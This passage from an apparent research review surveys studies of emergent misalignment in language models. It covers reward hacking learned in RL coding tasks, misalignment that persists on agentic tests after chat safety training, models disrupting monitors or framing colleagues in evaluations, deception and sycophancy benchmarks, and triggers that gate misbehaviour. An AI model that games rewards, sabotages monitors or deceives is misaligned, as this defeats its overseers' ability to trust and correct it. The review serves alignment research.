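A context can also be a way of using the model. In an agentic task, the model takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, instead of only replying to a user. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic compared agentic tasks with ordinary chat in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and the models learned to reward hack, or get a high score without doing the task as intended. The models also showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated tests.

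The team then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some agentic ones. This would happen if the safety training changed the situations in which the disposition was active but left much of it in place, or if chat and agentic misbehaviour had separate sources and the training affected only one of them.

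In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the work with open models and found a similar unevenness without any safety training after the reinforcement learning. They trained models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families on coding problems with three built-in ways to cheat. The most misaligned model, a version of Olmo 7B, gave misaligned answers to 4.4% of the questions from Betley's team but misbehaved 71% of the time in a test named Frame Colleague. Safety training on chat is therefore not the only possible cause of such a gap.

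Misbehaviour didn't split neatly between chat and action, though. The same Olmo model misbehaved only 3% of the time in a test of whether it would disrupt a monitor, while one GPT-OSS 20B model scored 14% on that test and 0% on Frame Colleague. Some tests may give a model more opportunity to misbehave. In a related Olmo 7B run, part of the effect may also have come from reinforcement learning in general, because a comparison model that couldn't cheat became slightly more misaligned too.

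Misbehaviour can also spread to similar tasks without the model developing a broad disposition to misbehave. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments that rewarded cheating. Unlike Golechha's team, they never told the models which cheats existed. After training, both models cheated more often in unfamiliar environments, especially those that resembled the training environments or had an obvious score. Their scores on the six tests from Anthropic's study stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it also did before training.

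Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of cheating strategies rather than a general drive for reward. A model with such a drive should have improved fairly evenly wherever it could game a score, but theirs often tried one exploit and stopped. Both models become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on written examples, so the kind of training seems to matter as well as the model. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may also have been too weak. Putting the standard questions into the format of the coding environments would help rule out misalignment that appears only in that context.

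Good dispositions can also depend on context. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of principles, one of which forbade gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for cheating on agentic coding tasks. It learned to cheat on those tasks despite the earlier training. On short text tasks, however, it still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b without the training in principles, so at least some of that training's effect remained there.

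### Subject and kind of task

Chat and agentic tests differ in many ways at once. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* separates two of these differences, subject and task, by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). The researchers fine-tuned each model on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations, then tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread less when the task changed than when the subject changed. Qwen, Llama and Olmo models all showed this pattern.

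Advice and tutoring were a partial exception, since misalignment spread easily between them. The researchers suggest this is because both let the model tell the user directly what to do. They also found higher misalignment rates on prompts that left more room for a coherent but harmful answer, which may be why summaries are harder to corrupt. Differences between prompts can't explain the whole pattern, because models trained on different tasks also differed on the same prompts.

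A student model can pick up context-dependent misbehaviour from a teacher model, and in one experiment the teacher largely determined where the student misbehaved. The student learned to match the predictions of a teacher that had become misaligned through medical tutoring. When the student trained on text from a different model, misaligned through sports summaries, it misbehaved in 61.5% of medical tutoring answers, close to the 65.2% it reached with the teacher's own kind of data. When the sports-summary model was the teacher and the medical-tutoring model supplied the text, the rate was 5.0%.

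An artificial version of the experiment gives the clearest example of a model learning something general whose activation depends on context. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on symbol sequences with five subjects and six tasks. Every task had two valid answers. They first trained the model to give the first answer in all 30 combinations of subject and task, then trained it for ten steps to give the second answer in just one combination. For the task in that combination, the share of second answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in every subject, including one that had almost nothing in common with the subject used in those ten steps. For the other tasks, the rise ranged from about zero to 78 points.

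The researchers then took a single direction from the one combination they had retrained and added it to the model as it was before retraining. Across all 30 combinations, the share of first answers fell from 96% to 23%. If the direction had worked only on the three tasks that retraining affected most, the other three would have kept the overall share at about 48% or higher, so it must also have changed answers in tasks where retraining had little effect. The model evidently had a representation that could act in many tasks, though retraining strongly engaged it in only some.

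This is suggestive, but the steering was five times as large as the natural change, and large edits can have effects that ordinary activity does not. The model also learned to prefer the first answer in all 30 combinations at once, which might have given it a shared mechanism for switching between answers. A language model's many values would lack such a mechanism. Steering had a weaker effect in a larger artificial world.

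Good behaviour spread more evenly than bad behaviour. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on good answers from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts covering all four tasks. These prompts are a better test than the eight standard questions because they include the kind of task on which each model went wrong, but they don't recreate every feature of the training prompts.

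### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues mostly concerns content. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, the team calculates (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model always misbehaves after fine-tuning. The team leaves out test items on the subject of the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained to give it doesn't count as emergent.

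They also fine-tuned control models, nearly all on the same prompts as the misaligned models but with good answers. The average score was 0.233 for the misaligned models and −0.023 for the controls, and the difference was largest for deception (0.429 against −0.114). The controls' training data had the same subject and format, so the bad answers must have caused most of the change.

Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% on the eight standard questions but scored 0.18 for discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Yet one common dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variation in the eight scores, and a second, mostly deception, accounted for another 9.8%.

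The common dimension may only mean that some models are easier to corrupt in every respect. The team subtracted each dataset's average before the analysis, so the remaining variation is between models trained on the same data. Those models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The common dimension therefore doesn't show that deception and discrimination share a representation within any one model.

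### How to locate a gate

Among studies of model internals, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a gate in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, using an inoculation prompt that described a malicious assistant. The smaller model gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

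The team then tried many other system prompts and recorded the model's activation just before each answer began. They measured the cosine similarity between this activation and the average activation over the training examples. The rank correlation between this activation similarity and the misalignment rate was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the suppressed habit was writing in capital letters, the correlation was at least 0.90 for activation similarity and slightly negative for text similarity.

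A cue therefore seems to work by putting the model into a state like the one it was in during training, even if the words are different. But some of the test prompts directly asked for bad advice, which might make an ordinary model misbehave too. Comparing each prompt's effect on the trained model with its effect on the original model would separate the two influences. Kwon and colleagues point out that their results are correlations and don't show that the similarity causes the misbehaviour.

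*Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that persona directions are themselves gates, which act early and open up many kinds of behaviour already stored in the weights. If so, there would be at least two steps to find. A cue would activate the persona direction, which would then activate the behaviours. The first step would determine the contexts in which the model misbehaves, and the second how varied the misbehaviour is.

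To locate a gate, researchers would need to give one conditionally misaligned model the same question with and without a cue, and measure the activations along a misalignment direction at each layer. If the direction is active only with the cue, the gate comes before it. If the direction is equally active in both cases but only the cued answers are bad, the gate comes after it, as in the earlier toy example where later layers did not respond to a signal below a threshold.

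The next step is to find the parts of the network that respond to the cue. Haseeb and Tahir's method, which copies the output of one attention head at a time from one model into another, could be adapted for this. They didn't test any cues, but the same copying could be done between cued and uncued runs of a single model. The uncued prompt would need neutral text of the same length in place of the cue, so that the positions in the two runs match.

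According to Dubiński and colleagues, Lasnier and colleagues studied models with deliberately planted triggers that made them switch language. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. A cue for misalignment might likewise use parts of the network that already select a persona.

Finally, the researchers would remove the cue and add the misalignment direction at about the strength it has when the cue is present. If the gate comes before the direction and the content is general, the same broad misbehaviour should return without the cue. They could repeat this with a direction taken from an unconditionally misaligned copy of the same model to test whether the two kinds of misalignment share a representation. Nobody appears to have run this whole sequence on a conditionally misaligned model.

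## Whether extended reasoning changes value representations

In Ngo's account of value systematization, a model might reason through a conflict between two of its goals, and later training might then write the conclusion into its weights. When a model reasons before answering, each token it writes affects the activations for later tokens, but the weights stay the same and a new conversation starts without those activations. A long conversation works the same way, except that the user supplies part of the text and the effects can build up over many turns. Training on reasoning does change the weights, so its effects carry over to later conversations.

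A model that treats two values as one halfway through an answer may be doing so only temporarily. Some change in activations is also normal during reasoning on any subject. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) found that models' internal representations shift considerably as they reason, and that post-training strengthens this shift. Evidence about values therefore has to come from studies that measure what the model favours, and few of those studies examine its internal representations.

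### Value functions before and after reasoning

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted value functions to the activations of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b before and after it reasoned. The model moved through a 9×9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and chose left, right, up or down. The team collected 3,194 of these decisions, and at each step also made the model choose before it reasoned.

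They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's values from its choices. The value of a state s is g(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is the model's average activation in that state and θ is a vector of fitted weights. Each move leads to a known next state, and the predicted probability of a move is proportional to exp(g) for that next state. If one move's next state has a value 1 higher than another's, that move is about 2.7 times as likely. They fitted one θ to the activations and choices from before reasoning, and another to those from after it.

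On states left out of the fitting, the value functions predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team cautions against comparing the two figures directly, because the choices made without reasoning were spread much less evenly across the four moves.

The belief-action gap measures how well the model's moves match its inferred values. It is the expected value of the best move minus that of the chosen move, given a probe's estimate of the current state. The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The probe's accuracy at reading the model's exact location also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%, so better information about the grid doesn't explain the smaller gap.

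Neither result shows that reasoning changed what the model values. The two fits use different activations and different choices, so they could differ even if the model preferred the same states throughout. The gap is also partly circular, because the value functions come from the model's own moves, and a function that predicts those moves better will tend to make them look more consistent. It would be more informative to check whether both functions rank the grid's 142 possible states in the same order.

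The team also tracked how decisions formed by interrupting the reasoning in 1,276 decisions at many points and forcing a choice. The average probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through, so much of the reasoning came after the decision. The earlier changes needn't involve values, since an agent that only wants to reach the goal can still change its mind about the route.

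The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the team combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Editing activations was much less effective. Steering the last 12 reasoning tokens toward a move produced it 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in a random direction did. Even replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision succeeded in only 20.8% of cases.

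### Revising a judgment or defending it

A model that reasons about a value could revise it or merely find arguments for it. Lu, Song and Wang tested the second possibility in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct along their valence-assent axis, derived from its judgments of value statements, and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering questions with known answers.

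Steering the model toward a wrong answer often led it to write a coherent argument for that answer. In one case it claimed that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet because i comes before h. On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered toward "no" and their biological relationship when steered toward "yes".

The effect extended to controversial statements with no agreed answer. As steering changed from negative to positive, the model's arguments and conclusions both moved from opposition to support. The conclusions moved more (slope 0.785) than the arguments (slope 0.467), so steering probably also affected the conclusions directly. At the strongest negative setting, 66.7% of the arguments still counted as sound, compared with 36.7% at the strongest positive setting. A sound argument is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its judgment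 by reasoning.

This experiment shows that a model's reasoning can justify a judgment that researchers have imposed on it, but not that its reasoning usually works this way. A more informative test would steer the model only before it starts to reason. If the effect faded as the model wrote, the reasoning would be correcting the imposed judgment, and if it lasted, the reasoning would be justifying it.

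*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for the same pattern without steering the model toward a judgment. It studies cases in which a prompt hints at an answer and the model argues for that answer, even when it does not acknowledge the hint. The study tests whether probes trained on activations from just before the reasoning begins can predict this behavior. Accurate predictions would suggest that the model already favors the answer before it writes any argument. But accepting a hint is different from holding a value, so the result would apply to values only by analogy.

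Reasoning can also weaken a disposition the model already has. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that help models refuse requests by attending less to the reasoning text, which limits how much the reasoning can affect the refusal. If these heads attended to it more, the model might comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, even though its representation of refusal had not changed.

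### Drift during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on short prompts and applied it to longer conversations. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by a true or false answer. The probe learned to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's activations at the answer.

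The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The factuality probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B. These probes may have been tracking which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers trained a new factuality probe on data that included opposite-day prompts. They did not retrain the ethics probe this way, and the later experiments concern only factuality.

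During some conversations, even the improved probe's scores reversed for questions about the topic of conversation, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In one of these conversations, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

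These changes seem to reflect the role the model is playing. In an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. A lasting change in values would probably not reverse whenever the speaker changed. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly restored the original scores. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model took part. Gemma's 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed in either conversation.

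A fixed probe can still separate the answers but give them the wrong labels. Suppose it scores a true answer +2 and a false one −2 at the start of a conversation, and later scores them −1 and +1. The true answer's score minus the false one's has gone from 4 to −2. The direction may not have changed, since the probe still works on general questions. The model may only have changed where it places certain answers along that direction. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues' preference probe gave harmful answers higher scores when Gemma played an evil persona.

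This could mislead a researcher who is looking for merged values. Suppose a probe for honesty trained on medical conversations also works on code reviews. If the user then gets the model to play a programmer who hides bugs, the probe might score hiding them as honest. The researcher might conclude from this failed transfer that the model has two separate honesty values, even though its weights are unchanged and a new conversation would restore the original result. Testing unrelated questions at the same point in the conversation and training a new probe there would help distinguish a changed score from a changed direction.

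The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" in a short prompt but more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras after the chakra conversation. Its effect stayed the same after the consciousness conversation. The direction came from the token just before the answer, not the answer itself, so this result doesn't show that the direction used by the factuality probe had changed its function. The study also covered only a few conversations.

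### Survey answers and self-written prompts

Behavioural studies can compare far more models, but they measure only what models write. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models survey questions about ten basic values, such as achievement, tradition and security. When the models reasoned before answering, their average scores rose by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, and fell by 0.014 for power. These shifts are small compared with the average distance between people across all ten values, which is 0.527. With reasoning, instruction-tuned models generally moved toward the human average, while base models moved less consistently.

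Reasoning also made the stated values less context-bound in most respects. Zhang and colleagues placed the survey questions in situations involving economic pressure, social norms, hierarchy or risk to the community. With reasoning, their overall measure of sensitivity to these situations fell from 1.58 to 1.39, or about 12%, although sensitivity to risk rose by 13%.

A model's value profile can also vary with the format of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied five older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They inferred each model's values from its short choices in everyday dilemmas, and separately from the order in which it presented arguments in long answers. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. This may be partly because argument order and choices measure different things. Still, a model with a more consistent survey profile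 might not show the same profile in longer answers.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) probably covers the longest process of reflection studied so far. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. The model had no goal in some runs and was asked to make itself happier or better in others. The longest of the 54 runs mentioned here, with GPT-4o, reached 101 rounds.

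The values of clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt. The wording was less stable. In 22 runs, a later prompt lacked the vocabulary that an earlier prompt had contained for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty).

One run looks like small-scale value systematization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a 269-word prompt and ended with an eight-word one: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In its own tests, the model found no loss compared with a 50-word version. It may have replaced many instructions with a few broad values, but a simpler explanation is that its weights already produced most of the behaviour, so the prompt made little difference.

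Stroganov's other tests support the simpler explanation. For 20 of its changes, GPT-4o compared answers written under the old and new prompts in a blind test, and it showed no reliable preference in any of them. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own initial answers than to those of the other models. The study didn't measure activations, and the rewriting didn't change the weights, so it can't show whether any internal representations merged.

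### Why consistent answers are weak evidence of merging

More careful decisions can make a model more consistent without changing its values. Suppose it has separate representations of honesty for medicine and code, and each leads it to choose the honest answer 80% of the time. If the choices are independent, both are honest or both are dishonest 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If reasoning raises each rate to 95%, agreement rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, even though the representations are as separate as before. Decisions sharpened in a similar way during reasoning in the grid experiment.

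Written reasoning can also make separate values produce the same behavior. Suppose the honest answer has a score of 2 in a medical conversation and −1 in a code review, and the model gives it whenever the score is positive. If the model first writes that it should always be honest, and this adds 3 to both scores, they become 5 and 2. The model is then honest in both settings, but only because both decisions depend on the same sentence. Deleting that sentence would restore the original difference in behavior. This is a realistic possibility because transplanted reasoning strongly affects gpt-oss-20b.

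Inconsistency also doesn't show that values are separate. A model with one general honesty value may apply it differently in two situations because it plays a different role in each or misunderstands one of the situations. To show that reasoning had merged two values, researchers would have to run the same ablation test as for fine-tuning. To show that the merger lasted, they would have to repeat the test in a new conversation without the earlier reasoning.

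### Training on reasoning

A lasting merger is more plausible after training. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of written reasoning about subjects such as maths and code. The examples contained no harmful content, but the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the 3B model and from 13% to 25% for the 7B model.

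Before the fine-tuning, the team extracted two directions from each model. The safety direction was the average activation for refusals minus the average for compliant answers, and the reasoning direction was the average for correct solutions minus the average for incorrect ones. After the team corrected for the uneven spread of activations, the cosine between the two directions was negative from the middle layers onward, with an average magnitude of only about 0.13. Moving activations along the reasoning direction would therefore also move them slightly away from refusal.

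As predicted, fine-tuning moved the 7B model's activations away from refusal in every layer the team focused on. In the 3B model, activations moved away from refusal in some layers and toward it in others, and the average shift was almost zero, although the loss of safety was about as large as in the 7B model. The coupling between the two directions therefore explains the 7B result better than the 3B one.

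After fine-tuning, both models still represented harmful requests as harmful, since a probe could identify them with 98% accuracy. But a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The team concludes that the models still recognised harm but no longer acted on it. That seems too strong, since the 3B model still left about 80% of the harmful requests unfulfilled and the 7B model about 75%.

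The team then repeated the training with a penalty on the squared distance that activations moved along the safety direction. The models regained their safety and kept their performance on reasoning tests, although the penalty sometimes had to cover more layers because the shift reappeared outside the original ones. This suggests that learning to reason had not fused with a tendency to comply, since blocking that tendency should then have damaged reasoning.

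Yan and colleagues found something closer to fusion, with activations for reasoning and safety more entangled in neurons important for safety than in control neurons, particularly after fine-tuning on certain patterns of reasoning. But reasoning is an ability rather than a value, so neither study shows two values becoming one. Zhu and colleagues also didn't reproduce the combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning in Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or when they trained the 3B Qwen model on a different maths dataset.

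Their experiments also used supervised examples, not reinforcement learning that rewards successful reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed the personas mentioned in o3-mini's reasoning, but that training rewarded bad answers, so what is rewarded may matter more than the reasoning.

No published study appears to have measured several value directions in the same model before and after reasoning, or before and after training that rewards reasoning. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (Reddy and Liu, 2026) finds that reasoning about value conflicts can improve moral reasoning, but the geometry in its title refers to the loss landscape, which describes how a model's error changes with its weights, not to value directions.

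In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity from 14 models, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They found that the directions were largely separable, that their arrangement emerged during pretraining, and that later training changed it selectively. The same method could compare a model before and after training on reasoning, but they studied instruction tuning instead.

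The choice of contrast would matter in such a study. One existing method takes the average activation for each value and subtracts the average for the other four. This removes anything all five share, including any general moral direction that training might have created. With equal numbers of examples, the five resulting vectors always add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −0.25 however much the values have merged. The other existing contrast compares each value with breaches of ordinary social convention. It would keep a shared moral component, so it could show whether that component had grown.
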